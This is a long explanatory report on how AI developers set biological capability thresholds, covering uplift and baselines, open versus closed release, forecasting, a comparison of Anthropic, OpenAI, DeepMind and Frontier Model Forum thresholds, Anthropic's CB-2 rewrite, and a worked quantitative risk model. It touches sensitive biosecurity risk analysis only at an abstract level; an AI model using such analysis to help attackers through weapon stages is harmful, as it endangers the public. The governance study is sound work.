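# Setting Risk Thresholds for AI Biological Capabilities: Present and Anticipated

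## What a biological capability threshold is, and why timing matters

A biological capability threshold is a stated level of an AI model's ability to help cause large-scale biological harm, through advice or design. When a model reaches that level, specified safeguards or limits on release apply. Companies that build the most capable models write these thresholds into published safety policies and test new models against them. They release models below the threshold as usual. If a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's files, or, as a last resort, withhold the model.

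Capability is a proxy for risk, which is what people worry about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk that someone treats as unacceptable. Other industries express such thresholds as numbers. American aviation rules cap the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

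Nobody can estimate precisely how much a given AI model adds to the chance of a biological attack. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company set a limit on risk, work out the capability at which a model would exceed that limit, and then base its decisions mainly on capability, which it can test. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure but cruder, and they would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

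In practice, companies set capability thresholds before setting clear limits on risk, which left it unclear what should follow from a test score. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found many capability thresholds but no clear limits on the risk behind them. Two years later, experts who spoke to Teran (2026) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's survey *AIxBio Horizon Scan* still complained that the field had produced tests without first settling how much risk it would tolerate.

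### Uplift and its baseline

A biological capability threshold is meant to capture uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use the model, compared with a stated baseline of the tools and information the tester assumes they already have. Suppose that 5 in 100 people with a little scientific training would complete a difficult task using a search engine and textbooks, and that 8 in 100 would complete it with a model. The uplift is three percentage points, or 60% more successes. Most thresholds depend on whether uplift is "significant", or on a similar word, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, acknowledges in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* that the meaning of "significant" remains a matter of judgement.

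The choice of baseline can substantially change the measured uplift. If widely available tools improve over the next year, 8 in 100 people might succeed without the newest model and 11 in 100 with it. The uplift is again three points compared with current tools, but six compared with the original tools, with which 5 in 100 succeeded. After five such rounds, a developer who always compares with current tools has reported three points each time, while the success rate has risen from 5 in 100 to 20. The Frontier Model Forum describes a fixed baseline year as protection against this shifting baseline, though it adds that a fixed year may prove too inflexible as the surrounding risks change. Comparison with current tools measures marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of the models and tools already available. This is a reasonable way to assess a single release, but a poor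 guide to how dangerous the overall situation has become.

Uplift also depends on who receives it. Developers commonly set two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one (Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It crosses the upper one (CB-2 and Critical) if it can significantly help experts make novel or far more destructive weapons. Crossing the lower threshold increases the number of people who could cause a familiar kind of catastrophe, while crossing the upper one increases the harm a few skilled people could cause. As of May 2025, the Forum found that its members fully agreed only on the importance of the lower threshold.

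The two groups gain different things from the same model. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A state programme gains less in relative terms, but its staff and equipment could make even a small improvement matter more in absolute terms. Chan and colleagues also find that uplift so far appears mainly in work done on a computer, and that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. A figure for uplift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was using the model and for what task. Because of the laboratory barrier, information alone may not be enough to produce a weapon,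 so the Forum concludes that crossing the lower threshold should chiefly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

Biosecurity rules have long relied on lists of dangerous organisms. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that such lists give clear rules but a false sense of security, because modern biology can move a trait from one organism to another and a list drawn up in advance will miss whatever is new. They would define the threshold by capability instead and have evaluators concentrate on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because harm from agents that do not spread between hosts limits itself. Their approach is less clear than a list, since two competent people can disagree about whether a model has a capability.

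### Language models, design tools and agents

Most company thresholds were developed around general language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from text of every kind and can be used without special training, so they are the natural concern at the lower threshold. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data such as sequences or structures. They might predict the shape of a protein or propose a new one, but their output is of little use to someone who can neither judge it nor build it. They therefore matter mainly for the upper threshold, and they are still a long way from reaching it. Chan and colleagues treat designing a working protein, generating a whole genome, building a viable organism and building a hazardous one as separate achievements. They know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen that researchers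 then validated experimentally.

AI agents blur this division. An agent is a language model that can plan a task, run other software and act on the results, so it can operate a design tool for someone who couldn't. Pannu and colleagues saw early signs of this. Teran reported that by spring 2026, agents that write and fix their own code had made the code behind biological tools much easier to use. Some of her experts also noticed a pause in connecting language models to such tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI were being cautious. Automated laboratories could still handle only particular workflows.

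Agents complicate setting a threshold in two ways. The surrounding software can make a system more capable than the model alone, so testing only the model may underestimate the system's ability. Different developers may also supply the parts on different terms. Chan and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that its compilers examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how hard it was to get. A company that restricts access to its language model should probably assume that the design tools are already easy to get.

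### Closed and open release

A closed model is available only through its developer's service. Every request passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block answers, shut accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most come without the training data and code that full openness would require. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, developed the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

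Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional. A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot take an open one back, because people it does not know about hold copies and may have altered them and passed them on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out a range of release formats and draws the dividing line where release becomes irreversible. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues give an example of how quickly others can change a model after its release. The creators of Evo, a design tool for DNA, left a sensitive category of viral data out of its training as a precaution and then published the weights, as academics normally do. Within weeks, and without the creators having any say, other scientists had trained the model further on the kind of data that had been left out. That data concerned a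 benign family of viruses, and no harm came of it.

Open release can still be the right choice. Outside researchers can inspect an open-weight model properly, organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. There are also intermediate options, such as giving vetted researchers access first, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release instead of a single choice between open and closed. But open weights do change the risk that goes with a given capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its estimates of harm. It sets exposure at 1 for a publicly available hosted model and below 1 for restricted access, and allows it to exceed 1 for open weights.

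### Present and anticipated capability

The first company frameworks date from 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to monitor how close a model was to breaching a threshold, to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks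 below them. Each company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model would be used, and Anterola and colleagues find the results hard to compare. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union named meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons as one such severe risk, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The first precautionary triggers came in 2025, when several companies strengthened safeguards on new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

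These measures are based on a model's present capability. A company tests a model it has built and acts if the model has crossed the threshold or, under a precautionary trigger, if the tests can no longer show that it hasn't. A company looks ahead a little when it monitors how close a model is to a breach, as promised in Seoul, or sets an early-warning level below the threshold so that preparations start before a model reaches it, but both steps still cover only the company's own models.

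Governing by anticipated capability means acting once it is probable enough that some model, from any developer, will cross the threshold within the time preparation takes. If T is the time until the first such model appears, L is the time preparation takes, and p is the probability at which waiting becomes unacceptable, the rule is to act once P(T ≤ L) ≥ p. Applying it requires a forecast of T, a realistic estimate of L, and someone with the authority to choose p, whereas the present-capability rule requires a test result.

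Suppose a company finds in January that its new closed model has crossed the lower threshold. It does everything its policy requires, including filtering requests and closing the accounts of people who probe for weapons advice. In September, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. An eight-month lag is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update that year, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The first company's filters still work after September, but anyone they would have stopped can download the other model and avoid them. The threshold has worked as intended, but it has delayed access to the capability by only those eight months.

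Under present-capability rules, the only decision left before September is the second developer's. It may test its model and hold it back, but the outcome then depends on the next developer, and on each one after that. It may instead have no threshold or a looser one. It may also argue that its marginal risk is small because an equally capable model is already on the market. The better the first company's safeguards work, the weaker this argument seems, because the second developer would be releasing an unguarded model when the existing one is guarded.

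Now suppose that the most useful preparation is a law requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and that such a law takes 18 months to pass and take effect. A government that starts in January, on the day of the first company's announcement, would finish the following July, ten months after the open weights came out. To be ready by September, it would have had to start in March of the previous year, ten months before any model had crossed the threshold, so no test of an existing model could have prompted it to start. The law may take even longer than 18 months. US senators introduced a bipartisan bill of this kind in February 2026, and according to Teran's scan that spring, it was unclear whether the bill would advance within the following 6 to 18 months.

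Anticipation is unnecessary if preparation takes less time than the lag. The closed model's crossing then gives enough warning, provided that the company makes it public and somebody outside the company is ready to act on it. A developer that needs three months to test its own open-weight model thoroughly can wait for that warning, but a legislature usually has to start preparing earlier.

Acting on a forecast is risky because the forecast may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in 2024 about biological models, acknowledged that it is hard to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, but they still wanted governance in place immediately because the ingredients might already exist. The lag between closed and open models could also grow. Teran reports that some of the strongest biological capabilities increasingly depend on private data, and that Alibaba, until now a major publisher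 of open models, may be turning towards closed releases. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the measure. Screening DNA orders would offer some protection even against an attacker who had never used an AI model, while withholding a model's weights burdens its legitimate users from the first day, so a probability high enough to justify screening may not justify withholding weights.

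## How existing thresholds are worded

Companies usually state a biological threshold in a sentence or two. The wording covers who might get help from a model, what kind of help counts, how severe the harm would have to be and, in some cases, which tools the company compares the model with. A small change to any of these can determine whether a model crosses the threshold, and whether it would still cross it a year later.

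The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July contains CB-1 and a newly rewritten CB-2. The other companies' texts are older. When Anterola and colleagues compared the three developers in July 2026, they used OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. DeepMind has a single threshold in this area, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1. The Frontier Model Forum drew its consensus threshold from its members' policies as of May 2025.

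| Threshold | Who gets help | Kind of help | Severity of harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Takes the place of a scarce specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example |
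| OpenAI High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create known threats | None stated | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop a novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle unaided | "Highly dangerous" for the expert's threat; none stated for the unaided cycle | None stated |
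| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None stated |
| Frontier Model Forum consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | Significantly enables them to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | None stated | Other available resources |

### Who gets help, and with what

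The four lower thresholds (CB-1, High, DeepMind's and the Forum's) are similar, partly because the companies borrowed from each other. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Anterola and colleagues think it would be easier to reach a common standard for the lower thresholds than for the upper ones, but they warn that the companies agree only on vague phrasing. The phrasing also differs in ways that could change a decision.

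OpenAI uses "novice" to mean a person with a basic technical background, although the word suggests someone with no training. Microsoft, in the policy text that the Forum reproduced, calls a person with a general science education "medium-skilled" and keeps "low-skilled" for someone below that. It rates a model High if the model gives a medium-skilled person meaningful uplift towards a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't cover low-skilled people. The two companies can therefore give the same model different labels even if they agree about what it can do.

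DeepMind describes its actors by their resources, not their training. Anterola and colleagues take "low to medium resourced" to imply roughly the same expertise that the other companies have in mind. That is a reasonable guess, but a doctoral student working alone has plenty of expertise and very little money, and would fit DeepMind's wording more clearly than OpenAI's.

The choice between "and" and "or" can also matter. Anthropic's CB-1 covers help to make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. The Forum's version uses "or", and OpenAI's High requires only help with creating the threat. On a strict reading, a model that helped a great deal with production but not at all with deployment would cross OpenAI's threshold and the Forum's but not Anthropic's. In May 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold was called CBRN-3, used "or", and had no clause about catastrophic damage, so on paper CB-1 is harder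 to cross than its predecessor. The difference has probably had little practical effect so far, because Anthropic has taken the precaution since May 2025 of treating its leading models as having crossed the lower threshold.

Some companies add a condition about reliability. Amazon's threshold refers to a non-expert who could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta's to small groups who can "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. These words set an absolute level of success, which is different from uplift. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 10%. That tenfold increase would arguably be "meaningful" or "significant", but a 10% chance would not be reliable.

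OpenAI's High threshold and the Forum's consensus don't specify severity. "Known biological or chemical threats" could include an attack that harms a handful of people as well as one that starts an epidemic, so whoever applies the threshold has to decide how much harm counts. DeepMind's threshold is based on severity. Its May 2025 version described significantly assisting a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols and substantially increasing their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The September version replaced this with "additional expected harm at severe scale".

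Anterola and colleagues describe such a difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's is based on what a model can do and DeepMind's on the harm that would result, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's. The biological thresholds differ in a similar way. Expected harm depends on the model, but also on how many people would attempt an attack and how well society could contain it. An unchanged model could therefore drop below DeepMind's threshold if DNA screening improved, or rise above it if some event made more people interested in biological weapons.

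The upper thresholds have less in common. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, such as a new agent comparable to those in the top-risk category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human involvement. This second criterion covers existing regulated agents as well as novel ones. Anthropic has no separate clause for automation, and DeepMind has published no equivalent of either company's upper threshold. Anterola and colleagues add that OpenAI has not yet turned Critical into a working test in its published evaluations. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 presents the company's tests as a way to rule Critical out.

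### The choice of baseline

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Amazon and Meta compare theirs with whatever else is publicly available at the time. Because this second baseline moves, a model can drop back below a threshold it has already crossed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 in 100 people would succeed with a model released in 2026, and that its developer counts an uplift of five percentage points as significant. With the tools of 2021, 3 in 100 would have succeeded, so the uplift is nine points. With the other tools available on the day of release, 6 in 100 would succeed, so the uplift is six points. The model crosses the threshold on either comparison. A year later, better tools have raised the success rate without the model to 9 in 100. The uplift is still nine points over the 2021 tools but only three over current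 ones. If the developer's policy uses current tools as the baseline, the model is now below the threshold even though it is as capable as before. The developer could then remove the safeguards without violating the policy.

Open-weight models make uplift fall faster. Once someone publishes a model's weights, that model becomes one of the "other available resources", and the uplift from equally capable models immediately drops to zero. With a moving baseline, only the first developer to release the capability crosses the threshold, whereas under OpenAI's wording later developers would cross it too.

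A fixed baseline year also has drawbacks, as the Forum warned. Eventually every new model crosses the threshold, which then no longer separates models that need stronger safeguards from those that don't. Testing is also awkward, because a control group in 2026 has to work as if it were 2021, without AI-written answers in its search results or anything its members have since learned from chatbots. A dated baseline still seems the better choice for a threshold meant to warn people, because the warning still applies after earlier models have crossed the threshold.

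Anthropic's baseline has changed. In May 2025, its lower threshold compared full access to a model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current CB-1 contains none of these details, so a reader can't tell whether "significantly help" means compared with 2023 or with today. A footnote to CB-2 mentions 2023 as an example, but refers to that year's best AI models, not its online resources. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic partly makes up for the gap by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

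The word "additional" in DeepMind's biological threshold implies a comparison, but the threshold doesn't specify with what. For the company's cyber threshold, Anterola and colleagues record a comparison with a world "without generative AI", which in practice is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The Forum words the consensus in two ways. One version compares models with "other available resources", and the other with the expertise, resources or time "traditionally required" to create a biological threat. A model could stop crossing the threshold under the first version but still cross it under the second.

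### How Anthropic rewrote CB-2

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic admitted that both of its biological thresholds were difficult to apply. It wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", as quoted by Anterola and colleagues. At the time, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons, but said that this reading did not correspond to the risks its policy was about. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2 and said that it would probably revise the wording.

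The wording was hard to apply because almost any good research tool helps an expert team. Only the word "significantly" separated a dangerous model from a merely useful one, and Anthropic had never said how much help was significant. With wording like this, a company can follow the text and declare that a model has crossed the threshold, even if it thinks the crossing is meaningless, or it can follow its own sense of what the text was for. Anthropic did the second, so outsiders could not check its decision against the published sentence.

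Anthropic replaced the sentence on 26 May. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to get all the way from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote suggests that "a small number" means hundreds. In its public log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) explains the change only as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording shows that Anthropic believes the main barrier to such weapons is the shortage of people who know how to make them, so the danger comes when a model can supply that expertise.

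The revision lowered the required harm from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse, but considerably raised the help a model must provide. A model that lets a team finish in one year instead of three, when the team already employs the right specialist, would have counted as giving significant help under the old wording. It doesn't meet the new wording because it hasn't replaced anybody. A model that could handle most of the stages but failed at one would not meet it either, even if the team could find someone to do the remaining stage.

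Anthropic published its next Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its models, on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reviewed it at length and objected to the new threshold on two grounds. He accepted the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worried about considering only that one. He also objected to how companies change such rules. If a model technically crosses a threshold and seems harmless, he now expects the developer to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would let a company loosen a rule on good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for loosening one while a decision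 is pending.

His second objection is more serious. The old wording was too loose, and the new wording describes an event that evaluators can recognise. But Anthropic made the change a month after conceding that existing models met the old wording as written, and the change removed the question of whether those models had crossed the threshold. A company could avoid most of the suspicion this timing creates by judging its existing models under the old wording, accepting the consequences, and applying the new wording only to later models.

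The new wording also leaves room for judgement. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an assessment focused on whether models can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. The new wording doesn't mention acceleration, so Anthropic's evaluators may be assessing more than the threshold strictly requires. Erring in that direction is safer, but it shows that the wording still doesn't settle what evaluators should measure.

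CB-1, meanwhile, has the same wording in July 2026 as it had in April, when Anthropic found it hard to judge. The company may have had less reason to revise it because it already applies the CB-1 safeguards, so whether a new model has crossed the threshold makes little practical difference.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less definite. For a model that crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but says it cannot commit to these on its own. It also says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers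 for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

### Future models and open release

All six thresholds are in the present tense. OpenAI's describe what a model "can" do, and DeepMind's describe the uplift it "provides". Anthropic's refer to AI systems in general because they also serve as recommendations to other developers. Its Risk Reports, however, cover its own models, up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic commits to comparing its current and future models with competitors' only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and is defending a decision partly on grounds of marginal risk.

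Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the threshold, so that a somewhat larger successor wouldn't cross it unnoticed. After a year, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from the threshold. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

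The current policy contains forecasting language, though not for biology. In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon develop" one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that can base a commitment on this kind of forecast could write one for biological capabilities too. It might promise, for example, to begin sharing detection advice with governments once it expects an open-weight model to cross CB-1 within a year.

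None of the six thresholds mentions whether a model is open or closed. This is sensible for a definition of capability, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make it more capable. But the safeguards attached to the thresholds mostly assume a closed model. For CB-1, Anthropic relies on filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security for the weights. It recommends that any developer show that its products or stolen weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. A developer who publishes the weights gives up control of the product, and protecting the weights from theft no longer matters. If the recommendation applies to such a developer at all, it seems to rule out open release of a model that crosses CB-1, unless the developer can show that the model is safe in anybody's hands.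 Anthropic doesn't state this conclusion in the threshold, and the developers most likely to need it are unlikely to infer it from a recommendation about products and stolen weights.

The companies recognise that their own thresholds can't control what others release. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. Anterola and colleagues note that DeepMind acknowledges its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

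### How the frameworks score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies, according to Anterola and colleagues.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

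Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite. The finding about risk tolerance still fits the six thresholds compared here, which contain a few concrete markers, including the years 2021 and 2023, an undergraduate degree, millions of dollars and COVID-19, but no probability of an attack and no number of deaths.

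Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. They argue that stating the tolerable risk explicitly would make such weakening visible, and that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to distinguish it from honest adaptation. Anthropic publishes both a log and marked-up versions of its policy, so anyone can see that CB-2 changed in May. But because Anthropic has not stated a risk limit for either version, nobody outside the company can work out whether the new CB-2 allows more risk than the old one.

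Stelling and colleagues calculated that if a company copied the highest-scoring policy on each criterion, its framework would still score only 54% overall. It would score 75% for governance, where companies can copy established practice from other industries, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerable level of risk and tying thresholds to it.

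## Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk. To do this, a company needs a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to people getting hurt. The company uses the risk model to estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Companies already did some risk modelling in 2024, but Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely it was to do so. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because a catastrophe also requires somebody who wants to cause one, can get access to the model and can overcome society's defences.

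Koessler and colleagues want the estimate to inform the threshold without dictating it. A company might learn that its threshold allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. That is sensible while the estimates are this poor, but it also lets a company disregard any estimate it dislikes. The company should probably write down what would count as a good reason before it sees the estimate.

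### Choosing the limit

Most regulators seem to copy their limits from another industry or country, and the limits they could copy differ enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the acceptable likelihood of accidents that kill 1,000 people. It ranges from one in a million per year for transport of dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

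The right number also depends on which harms and what period the limit covers. American rocket-launch rules used to set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A limit for biological attacks alone should be a fraction of what a company would tolerate from AI as a whole. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit the business calendar, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. An annual estimate would leave out any harm that a model released this year causes in later years.

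For risks that exist without AI, they would usually limit the increase in risk and state that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They are less sure what baseline to use. If a company may include the models it expects its competitors to release, each company can justify being reckless on the grounds that the others will be.

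### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn the risk model into a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for an attacker who makes little or no use of AI.
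4. Choose measurements of AI ability that bear on each quantity. In practice these are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as the AI's ability rose.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of harm per year.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, lists Murray and colleagues' work on this method among the few publications the field has built on. They developed the method on cyberattacks and believe it would also work for biological weapons, but they have not tested it there in depth.

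The fifth step connects harm to something a company can test. The experts see a benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can do more than nine times in ten. They then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to get through a given stage. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. Joining the points gives a curve that relates test performance to the attacker's chance of success. Someone setting a threshold chooses the highest tolerable chance and uses the curve to find the corresponding test performance.

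A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. In the companion study on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts produced estimates for one scenario. The researchers experimented with using language models in place of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

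In the sixth step, a computer picks a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times with new picks. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of results from which a company can estimate, for example, the probability that annual deaths would exceed a given number.

### The formula

For one scenario, the calculation is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

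Murray and colleagues split the attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, since AI could draw in new people and could also let each person try more often. The chance of success is a product over the stages of the attack:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₂ is the chance of passing the second stage for someone who has already passed the first, and so on. The condition matters because the same skills help at several stages. Suppose 10 people in 100 have good laboratory skills, and all of them pass two difficult stages that everyone else fails. Each stage on its own has a 10% success rate, and multiplying the two gives 1%. The true chance of passing both is 10%, because everyone who passes the first also passes the second.

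### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical attack has five stages. Without AI, an attacker's chances of completing each stage are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the chance of completing all five is 0.0018, or about one in 560.

Model A gets full marks on a test of first-stage knowledge and raises the chance of success at that stage from 0.5 to 1, but the overall chance only doubles, to 0.0036. Model B adds nothing at the first stage and raises each of the last three chances by half, to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.45. An attacker using Model B still fails more often than not at each of those three stages, yet the overall chance more than triples, to about 0.0061.

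Model B raises the overall chance of success more because the later stages have more room for improvement. Raising a stage's chance of success from p to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1/p, which is two for the first stage of this attack and five for a stage at 0.2.

A threshold tied to a knowledge test would flag Model A but not Model B. Once every new model gets full marks, the test also can't show differences between them, even if the models keep getting better at helping with the later stages. A developer can infer from a perfect score that the first stage no longer protects anyone, but can't infer anything about the other four. It would still be a mistake to ignore knowledge, since doubling the chance of success doubles the expected deaths, whichever stage is responsible.

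Suppose there is one attempt every two years and a successful attack kills 20,000 people on average. Without AI, the chance of success is 0.0018, so the expected toll is 0.5 × 0.0018 × 20,000, or 18 deaths a year. Model A adds another 18 and Model B about 43. If the company will tolerate 30 added deaths a year, its threshold is the level of capability that raises the overall chance of success to 0.0048, which only Model B exceeds.

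The result depends heavily on the limit. Model A adds 0.0009 to the annual chance of a successful attack. The British rules on dangerous substances treat an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable if its annual chance is above one in 10,000. Model A's added risk is nine times that limit, and the attack would kill 20 times as many people.

The example also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If twice as many people tried because Model A improved their odds, there would be 72 deaths a year, an increase of 54, and Model A would be over the company's limit too. Murray and colleagues expect attempts to rise with the chance of success, but leave this out to keep their calculations manageable.

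The average of 20,000 deaths can also mislead, because it could come from 99 attacks that kill almost nobody and one that kills two million. Experts using this method estimate the average and their uncertainty about it. Murray and colleagues concede that this probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events cause much of it, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

### Stages with more than one route

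Giving a stage a single chance of success assumes that there is only one way through it. If an attacker who fails by one route can try another, the chance of getting through is:

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)

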